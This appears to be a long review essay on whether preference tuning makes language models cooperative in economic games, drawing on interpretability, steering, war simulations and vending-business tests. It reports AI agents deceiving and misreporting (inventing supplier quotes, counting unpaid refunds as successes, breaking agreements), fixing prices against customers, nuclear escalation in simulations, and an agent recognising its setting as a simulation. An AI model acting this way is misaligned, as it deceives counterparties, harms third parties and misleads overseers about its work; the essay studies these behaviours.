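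Models can choose differently when the same fact is reworded. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partner was to them, then gave the same information as a degree of difference. Gemini and GPT hardly changed their choices. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Gemma stopped cooperating unless the prompt described the partner as 0% different. If a trained value causes Gemma's cooperation, its effect depends on very specific wording.

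A stronger test of learned harmlessness would describe defection as morally wrong. The moralised prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the usual payoffs and the instruction to maximise points but offers a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". A model trained to avoid harmful acts should cooperate more when given this prompt. To attribute any increase to tuning, a researcher would also have to show that the base model reacts less to the same words.

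### Looking inside Llama 8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the network for the effect of the action words. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers that each add to a running set of numbers. A final step turns these numbers into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this final step after each layer to show which word would be most likely if processing stopped there. The researchers compared only the two action words, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

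The researchers used 50 prompts in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds. In Llama 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the lens showed Defect as more likely than Cooperate up to layer 23. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95.2% at layer 30 and fell to 39.3% in the last layer. The researchers call the late rise a cooperative override and the fall a correction.

The late rise appeared in all four versions of the prompt that used the words Cooperate and Defect, with peaks of 93% to 95%. It did not appear with Circle and Square, where the cooperative action ended at 15%. With those labels, the model mostly predicted that the players would repeat their earlier actions, whereas Cooperate and Defect kept the probability of cooperation between 36% and 39% despite a history of defection.

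However, this signal does not explain why Llama 8B cooperated or defected. The signal was almost the same in the four versions with the usual action names, but cooperation in those versions ranged from 2% to 100%.

The lens prompts also differed from those in the games by asking the model to think step by step and omitting its usual chat format. At the point of measurement, the most likely continuation was "Please respond with your answer", so the model was not about to name either action. The lens shows only which of two unlikely words was more likely, and that may have little to do with the model's eventual choice.

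### The signal in the base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a stronger signal for cooperation in the base version of Llama 8B than in the tuned version, which is evidence against preference tuning having taught the model to cooperate. In the base model, the probability of Cooperate passed 60% by layer 13, reached about 99% at layers 27 and 28, and did not fall in the last layer, where only the tuned model made a correction towards Defect.

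This is evidence against the idea that tuning created the signal, and it agrees with the checkpoint comparisons, in which base models on average cooperated more than their tuned versions. The researchers suggest that the tendency comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they did not test this. Post-training seems to have curbed it, but the comparison covers only one lineage and all of its post-training at once, so we cannot tell whether SFT or preference tuning was responsible.

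The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The base model was tested only with an earlier procedure and a different set of prompts, under which the tuned model peaked at about 80%. With the newer prompts, the tuned model peaked at 95%.

### Does the correction predict play?

The late rise also appeared in the two largest models. The probability of Cooperate peaked at 97% in both, then ended at 82.1% in Llama 70B and 58.9% in Qwen 72B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the final value, and therefore the size of the correction, matches how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step.

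The paper's own results contradict this. With step-by-step reasoning, the distance from equilibrium was 0.04 for Llama 8B, 0.29 for Qwen 72B and 0.00 for Llama 70B. On this scale, 0 means mutual defection and 2 means full cooperation, so Llama 70B cooperated least despite having the strongest cooperative signal. The paper mistakenly describes Llama 70B's result as full cooperation, although an earlier passage correctly describes it as close to the equilibrium.

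The final values fit the one-word answers better, since Llama 8B had the lowest value and was the only one of the three models to defect in the named game. But three models are too few to establish a relationship, because they would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

### Moving the choice

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared Llama 8B's activations on contrasting prompts and took the average difference as a direction for cooperation. To test whether this direction affects the model's choices, they changed the activations along it in two ways.

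Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's internal activations, here at three layers and at every word of the prompt. A multiple of −5 raised the probability of Defect from 61% to 99.5%, while +5 raised the probability of Cooperate to 51% and +10 raised it to 82%. The model's writing had visibly deteriorated by +10, and at ±20 it broke down into repetition.

Clamping is more precise. It sets the amount of the direction to a fixed value, and the researchers applied it at one layer and only at the last word of the prompt. As they raised the value from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of Cooperate rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's writing stayed fluent.

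These results show that a change along one direction can push the choice either way, but not that the model normally uses this direction to decide. When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got three directions nearly identical to each other but unrelated to the original. Clamping the new directions at 30 produced cooperation probabilities of only 8%, 21% and 51%.

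The random directions they used for comparison raise a further doubt. Changing the clamp value from −30 to 30 lowered the probability of Cooperate from 86% to 4% for one random direction and from 79% to 11% for another. The researchers dismiss these effects because their sign was inconsistent. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so reversing these two would make both look like directions for cooperation. The original direction may still be special because its effect rose smoothly across all twenty clamp values, but the paper gives only the results at the two extremes for the random ones.

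The direction also had the wrong effect in the Stag Hunt, where pushing towards "cooperation" made the model more likely to hunt the hare. A general inclination to cooperate should have favoured the stag. In the Battle of the Sexes and in Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict, moderate pushes did not reliably control the model's choices. The researchers tested these interventions only in Llama 8B, so the results provide little evidence about larger models.

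### Steering generosity

*Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) used similar methods to study what makes Llama 3.1 8B generous in a dictator game. Whether the instructions described giving or taking had the strongest influence, both on the choices and inside the network. The odds of a nonzero transfer were 2.9 times as high with the giving version. The taking version also allowed the model to take up to $20 from the other player, so this difference is not purely an effect of wording.

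Ma then used steering to try to strengthen or weaken the effect of telling the model that it was a woman, testing 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength. The effect of gender was statistically significant in 320 of them, and nearly always positive, even when the steering was meant to weaken it. Steering strength made almost no difference. Before any steering, the estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to be significant. With that estimate and margin of error, about a fifth of repeated experiments would give a significant positive result even if steering did nothing, which is close to the 17% Ma found.

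Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a clearer effect in Qwen2.5-7B. They created their direction by comparing altruistic and self-interested answers to 50 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker, then applied it in six games. In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 out of $100 without steering to $55 at a steering strength of 3.

The RLHF explanation depends on this kind of transfer from ordinary conversations to games. The result shows that such a link can exist inside a model, but it doesn't show that preference tuning works through it. Without steering, the model gave $15, which suggests that little generosity was active by default.

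Pushing in the opposite direction did not reliably make the model selfish. It gave slightly less at strengths down to −2, but stronger pushes made it more generous again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. If so, reducing a model's trained tendency to give would not necessarily make it maximise its own payoff.

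Steering sometimes changed the model's language more than its choices. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, a steering strength of 5 tripled the altruism ratings another model gave its answers but raised the amount it offered by only half. In trust games with a partner who had kept everything before, steering with a forgiveness direction made the model write more about restoring trust but send less money, so its explanations alone would have suggested the opposite effect on its choices. It often sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

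Sun and Zhang also made a separate direction for what the model expects of others. This direction changed predictions about the other player's generosity more than the direction for the model's own altruism did. The two directions only partly overlap, so training could make a model more optimistic about its partner without making the model equally generous.

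## Bluffing, threats and hard bargaining

In most of the games discussed so far, a fair player and a harmless player would make the same choice, because cooperating shares the gains and hurts nobody. They would choose differently in games that reward misleading or threatening an opponent. Bluffing in poker is fair, since everyone at the table has accepted the same rules, but a player who has learned never to mislead people cannot do it, and good opponents will exploit that.

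### What it costs never to bluff

Suppose Ann and Ben each put 1 point into a pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and Ben cannot see it. She can show it at once, winning the pot if it is high and losing it if it is low, or she can bet another point. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by betting a point too. If he calls, Ann shows her card and wins or loses the pot by the same rule. Ann always bets with a high card. The table gives her average gain per hand for three ways of playing a low one.

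| Ann's play with a low card | Ben always folds to a bet | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bets one time in three | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always bets | 1 | 0 |

If Ann never bluffs, she does well against Ben as long as he always calls. But once Ben notices that she bets only with high cards, he folds whenever she bets, and she breaks even. If she instead bluffs with one low card in three, she gains a third of a point per hand whatever Ben does. Against a good opponent, she gives up that gain by being honest, and a reputation for honesty makes things worse because Ben then knows when to fold.

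Refusing to punish defection can leave a player worse off. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who knows that a player will never retaliate can defect in every round, earning 5 points each time while the player earns nothing. If the player uses tit-for-tat instead, the implied threat of retaliation gives the partner a reason to cooperate, and both then earn 3 points per round.

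Honesty can be more profitable than lying when others are free to walk away. Suppose a seller gets one item a week, which has a 50% chance of working, and only the seller knows whether it does. A working item is worth 10 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is 6. A buyer who cannot trust the seller values the item at 5 on average and refuses to buy. A buyer who trusts the seller pays 6 for every item the seller says works, so an honest seller earns an average of 3 a week. Lying about a broken item earns 6 once, after which nobody buys again. If d is the probability of another week, honesty is at least as profitable as lying when 3d/(1 − d) ≥ 6, or d ≥ 2/3. An honest model that does badly in a single negotiation might therefore do well with regular customers.

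### Simulated wars

The best-known result in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and often betray them, comes from a specialised system that Meta built in 2022. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that the system's core planning came from an algorithm built on reinforcement learning. Its play therefore tells us little about what a tuned chat model would choose, although the game seems a natural test of whether a model will deceive.

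Rivera and colleagues had ordinary language models make the decisions, including a base model. Eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in the prompt that these actions would have real consequences. The table shows the results for the scenario that began without a conflict. The escalation score adds up the points for each country's actions per turn, with −2 for a conciliatory action and 60 for a nuclear one.

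| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and one of its justifications for a nuclear attack ended with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 never used them. This difference is consistent with harmlessness training suppressing violence, but GPT-4-Base also had not learned to follow instructions, and it saw a shorter record of events because less text fitted into its prompt. A player choosing at random among 27 actions would pick each one 3.7% of the time, so carelessness could account for much of the 7%.

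The other models all built up their armed forces despite their post-training, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5, which had gone through RLHF, had a slightly higher escalation score than the base model in all three scenarios. The results cannot show whether restraint put a model at a disadvantage, because the simulation had no winner.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000 on a scale the models did not see.

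Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its highest escalation level in a typical game was 175 (threatening gestures with nuclear forces) without a deadline, compared with 900 (beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack) with one. Payne suggests that RLHF rewarded GPT-5.2 for avoiding aggressive answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this, and he had no base model for comparison.

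The contrast is based on twelve games. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split between wins and losses this uneven about 6% of the time. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other details of the story varied with them.

Another possible explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint is that it expected its opponents to hold back, which would give it less reason to escalate regardless of what training had taught it about harm. Payne argues that it foresaw their aggression and held back anyway. But he also reports that it underestimated their next moves by 43 points on average, and describes it as repeatedly expecting more restraint than they showed.

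GPT-5.2 also may not have failed at its task. Payne assumed that each leader would seek the state's security, but the instructions did not state that goal explicitly. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to recover territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Giving up some territory to avoid a nuclear war is a defensible choice for a leader with no stated objective, even if the simulation records it as a defeat.

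GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, when random accidents built into the simulation raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Both strikes destroyed Gemini, so accidents may have contributed to two of the six deadline wins. Payne sees the lesser choices as a sign that trained restraint survived under pressure. In one of these games the model described its targets as strictly military, but the choice it made before the accident was already an expanded nuclear campaign.

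In that game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns. When it chose the nuclear campaign, Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2's announcement on that turn matched its choice, so its record of restraint caused the surprise, not a false signal. A player can exploit a peaceful reputation once, just as Ann's first bluff would work against an opponent who believed she never bluffed.

### Claude in the same crises

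Claude Sonnet 4's choices are hard to explain by a general tendency toward harmlessness. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and threatened strategic strikes in 64%, though it never started an all-out war. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements, as were 60% at high levels. It played six games without a deadline against other models and won all of them.

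Later Claude models were the most cooperative players in Affonso's games. They are different models, but Anthropic trained all of them to be harmless, so a developer's commitment to harmlessness does not predict restraint in every kind of conflict. OpenAI's models are also inconsistent. Payne recalls an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which they kept cooperating and did disastrously against hostile opponents, but in Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated after a defection.

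None of Payne's three models ever made a concession, even when losing, though they could choose from eight options ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender. A strong aversion to harm should have produced at least a few concessions. The models' roles may have discouraged them, since the prompts cast the models as leaders of rival superpowers and described some leaders as tolerant of risk or unpredictable. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a weapon, an idea that may have come from its prompt.

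A preference for inaction could also be mistaken for harmlessness. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, a tendency known as omission bias. They compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the bias probably comes from fine-tuning for use as chatbots, but this does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way.

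In a crisis game, doing nothing is usually the peaceful option, so omission bias and an aversion to harm predict the same restraint. A scenario in which inaction leads to harm could separate them. Payne's deadlines had a different purpose but come close to this test, because waiting meant certain defeat. GPT-5.2 stopped waiting under these deadlines, so a fixed preference for inaction cannot explain its play.

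### High-stakes dilemmas

The current version of *GT-HarmBench* has 1,535 stories that set cooperation against self-interest in situations where a bad outcome would hurt many people. GPT-5.1 wrote them from a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of one of six simple games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

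Each of the 15 models played against a copy of itself, and the pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. The table gives this rate for six of the models in three of the games, and the average for all 15 models.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
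| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

All 15 are finished products, apparently including no base model, and they differ almost as widely as the models in Affonso's study.

Most models defected when the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs. An aversion to harm would have this effect, because defecting no longer meant accelerating an arms race that endangers people. But limiting weapons is both the harmless choice and the cooperative one, so the result cannot separate an aversion to harm from a tendency to cooperate.

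Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each reached the best joint outcome 28 percentage points less often in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt should be easier for a player who wants the highest total payoff, because hunting the stag is also best for the player if the partner does the same. The results would fit a model that puts avoiding betrayal and risk ahead of maximizing the total. Such a model would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting exploits a partner who cooperates, but hunt the hare in the Stag Hunt, where that is the safe choice.

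The study also tested whether different rules would improve the outcomes by adding one of five arrangements to the prompts of six models. Without any change, the models averaged 62%. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the rate by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. These gains do not require any change in the models' values. The models that followed the mediator may simply have been obeying, which developers also train them to do.

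Two of the arrangements backfired in Chicken, where both players get their worst outcome if they both go straight and crash. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight themselves. This is hard bargaining against an opponent who has promised to yield. A model that prioritized avoiding harm would have swerved anyway, since one broken promise was enough to cause a crash.

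### Claude as a shopkeeper

When an agent trades on someone else's behalf, its generosity costs the client money. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The prompt told the model to generate profits, so its choices could be measured against an explicit goal.

The shop lost money. Employees persuaded the model over messages to give them discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for its 25% employee discount, the model praised the observation and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

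Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests for discounts. That could explain the discounts, but not all of the losses. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind, although agreeing would have pleased the customer and earned a large profit. The model also priced metal cubes below cost because it had not looked up their price, which is poor management. Anthropic thought that many of the mistakes came from a lack of suitable tools and careful prompts.

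The model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. In this shop, harmlessness in the usual sense did not visibly conflict with profit. The losses that training might explain came from the model's readiness to please whoever was asking.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits better prompts with curbing the unwise discounts, which suggests the generosity was a default that clear instructions could override. But the models and tools also changed, and the employees had started to get tired of asking for deals.

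Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another copy of the same model with sales targets to enforce. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it still gave money away in other forms, tripling refunds and doubling store credits.

Some of the remaining failures look like gullibility. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company supported one candidate. Claude, as the shopkeeper, believed the claim and eventually announced that a staff member had become the actual chief executive. Even a generous shopkeeper would have asked for proof if it had sound judgement. Anthropic still suspects that many of the problems stem from helpfulness training, but it did not run the shop with a version of Claude that lacked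 this training.

### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, in which later Claude models have been far less accommodating. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with suppliers who may try to exploit it. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, each model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

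According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while it was buying from others, and got a 40% lower price. It also invented rival quotes and counted refunds it had not paid among its successes. These lies went against the principles of its developer, Anthropic, under which Claude should be honest with the other side in a negotiation.

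This model cooperated the most in Affonso's games, where it had no stated goal, but here its score was its bank balance. The contrast supports the view that Claude's generosity in laboratory games is a default that a stated goal can override. The model also misled people for money here, which goes further than withholding a favour.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". Among the sellers, a cartel is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which undercutting the others is defection, so Opus 4.6 was cooperating with its rivals at the expense of customers who had no part in the agreement. A high cooperation rate in a two-player game cannot show whether a model would refuse to harm a third party.

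But Futurism also describes Opus 4.6 sending competing sellers to expensive suppliers and charging them high prices for chocolate bars when they were desperate.

### Did honesty reduce profits?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had each lied about refunds, formed cartels or used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price-fixing, and did so less often than the earlier models. It earned less than Opus 4.7.

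Honesty may not explain the lower profit, because Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often and probably lost details. It also did worse on another Andon Labs test, Blueprint-Bench 2. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, its published report on the model's safety tests, describes the model as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent. One weakness was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. A model that is easier to manipulate may well do worse against dishonest suppliers, whether or not it is honest itself.

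The improvement in conduct did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

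The following month, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that it did so while inventing supplier bids, ignoring complaints that called for refunds and breaking agreements with rival agents. The broken agreements cannot explain the record because, according to TechFeed, the $11,182 comes from five runs in which Opus 5 was the only agent, and the agreements were part of a separate Arena round.

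In that round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercut them. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either rival, but did not earn the most. A single round cannot establish whether breaking agreements increased earnings.

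### When the prompt rewards the opposite

TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because developers mostly measure honesty where deception brings the model no reward, and Vending-Bench rewards it with money. The Arena adds more pressure. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that threaten to shut down agents with low profits.

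Harmlessness training therefore did not reliably prevent deception when the task rewarded it. But a lie in the simulation may not show how the models would treat a real supplier. Retail Systems reports that the models had identified the setting as a simulation, where a false quote harms nobody. Deceiving a simulated supplier could then be more like bluffing at cards than committing fraud. By contrast, the employees who persuaded the shopkeeper to part with its stock were real people who wrote to it directly.

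That difference cannot fully explain why the shopkeeper was soft and the simulated trader ruthless, because the models and instructions also differed. A simple experiment would be to run the same Claude model with the same profit goal and vary only whether it believes its customers and suppliers are real. If it gives discounts to the people it takes to be real and lies to the others, its behaviour depends on whom it thinks it can hurt. If it lies to both, the instruction to make money has overridden its training in honesty.

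## Effects of step-by-step reasoning

Researchers can test why models cooperate by comparing how they play with and without step-by-step reasoning. A model that cooperates because it has failed to work out that defecting has a higher payoff should stop once it reasons more carefully, but one that cooperates because training taught it to value fairness should continue.

The comparison is harder to interpret when the reasoning comes from extra training, because that training may change a model's goals as well as its ability to calculate. DeepSeekMath, for example, almost stopped contributing in the public goods game after training on mathematics. If a model stops cooperating after reasoning training, its earlier cooperation was not necessarily a mistake, because the new training may have replaced one trained disposition with another.

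### Making one model reason

In the first experiment of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) avoided this problem by changing only the prompt. GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game in a group of four. Each player kept 100 points or contributed them all, and the group split double the total contributions equally, so a contributor got back only 50 points from its own contribution. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell to roughly 40%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

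More thought seems to have corrected a reasoning failure, but the reasoning steps may have supplied an aim as well as a calculation. GPT-4o also devised these steps, and in one published example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal the game's instructions did not set. Asking a model to respond again may also imply that its first answer was wrong. Random switching cannot explain the whole drop, because it would have left the rate near one half, not at 33%.

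Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a better comparison because users can turn its extended thinking on and off. With thinking on, its cooperation fell only from 100% to 96% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 99% to 93% in the public goods game. Its average gift in the dictator game fell from 41% to 32% of the points. Claude therefore kept most of its generosity when it reasoned, whereas Llama 70B went from full cooperation to almost none in the named Prisoner's Dilemma when it reasoned step by step.

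Claude's cooperation could still have been strategic. The prompts described future interaction as uncertain, so a model might have cooperated in case it met the same partner again.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Li and Shirado also compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game. The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning. For example, OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o.

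| Model | Average dictator gift | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models cooperated less in every game, but they still gave away 28% to 42% of their points in the dictator game. That is about as much as people give, even though keeping everything is the obvious way to earn the most. DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time despite not being a reasoning model.

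Part of the drop in cooperation in the two dilemmas may come from Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for the label "Option A". The prompts always listed cooperating first, as Option A. In two further games, Option A meant paying 6 points to remove 30 from a player who had failed to share or had taken from someone else. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A at least 96% of the time in all four games, while its reasoning counterpart chose it in 2% to 81% of trials, depending on the game. The gap between the two models was much smaller in the dictator game, which had no labelled options.

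Punishing another player uses up the punisher's own points, so a player who wanted only points would never do it in a single encounter. OpenAI's o1 punished players who had taken from a third party in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and 100% for DeepSeek-R1. As a responder in the ultimatum game, R1 demanded an average of 22% of the sum, more than twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. R1 never cooperated in the dilemmas, but it was clearly not maximising its own points. Its choices fit a concern for fairness combined with an expectation that others would defect. They fit a general aversion to harm less well, because punishment harms another player.

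Li and Shirado suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback made the ordinary models generous, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive tendency from poker-playing programs, but their experiments don't test either idea.

### Caution and depth of reasoning

Caution could also explain why o1 gave so much in the dictator game but rarely cooperated in the dilemmas. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning of o1-preview, an early version of o1, and found that it usually picked the action whose worst possible outcome was least bad. In the public goods game, a contributor may end with only 50 points, while a player who keeps its points has at least 100. A player that reasons this way therefore keeps its points, however much it cares about the others. In the dictator game, giving carries no risk of exploitation.

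Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 trials per game. They estimated each model's strategic depth, which is roughly the number of steps of thinking about other players' thinking that best explained its choices. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 4.74 in the basic competitive game but 0.14 in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma. The low score does not show that the model misunderstood the dilemma, because the estimate assumes that players care only about their own points. A model that recognised the dominant action but rejected it as unfair would also score low.

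Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably increase their depth. In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, the score fell for nine of 13 models, including GPT-4o, and rose for four. Longer reasoning did not reliably raise scores either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the basic competitive game, using about 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, and 3.55 in the basic cooperation game, using about 1,800. Harder games may require more reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1's extra reasoning often consisted of repeated self-doubt.

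### Varying the effort

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts suggested no goal. Ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. However, more reasoning effort does not always lower cooperation in a reasoning model.

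Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. But one of these models, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, and contributions in it varied widely, so the increase may be due to chance.

In a newer experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* varied the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash. The model played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 after learning how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own. Suppose the model takes 60% similarity to mean that, if it cooperates, a partner who would otherwise defect has a 60% chance of cooperating too. Cooperating then earns 1.2 points on average, and defecting earns 1. On this reasoning, a selfish player should cooperate whenever similarity exceeds 50%.

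Gemini's pattern of choices was much the same at all four effort settings, but its switch from defecting to cooperating was gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort. More reasoning brought its choices closer to the result of this calculation, which is to cooperate above the threshold and defect below it. This way of reasoning is controversial because the model's choice does not cause its partner's.

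In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether two generations of models could recognise a dominant action. Besides a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played a "harmony game" in which cooperating always earns the player more. The older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game, so they sometimes defected by mistake. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, cooperated every time.

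These newer models differed sharply in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a partner who reliably returned cooperation, Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Against exploitative partners, Sonnet 4.6 generally defected in the last round but cooperated in the harmony game, so it could tell the two games apart. Its last-round cooperation with the reciprocating partner is therefore hard to attribute to a failure to recognise dominant actions.

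De Melo and colleagues note that the two generations differ in more than reasoning. The newer models did better than the older ones in the harmony game even when the researchers reduced their thinking, which suggests that part of the improvement came from training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of runs.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

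A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, can rule out explanations that the choice alone leaves open. Suppose a model writes that defecting earns more whatever its partner does, then cooperates because exploiting the partner would be unfair. It has understood the payoffs and found the dominant action, so a misreading or failed calculation is unlikely to explain its choice, and the trace and choice together are better evidence of a value than cooperation alone.

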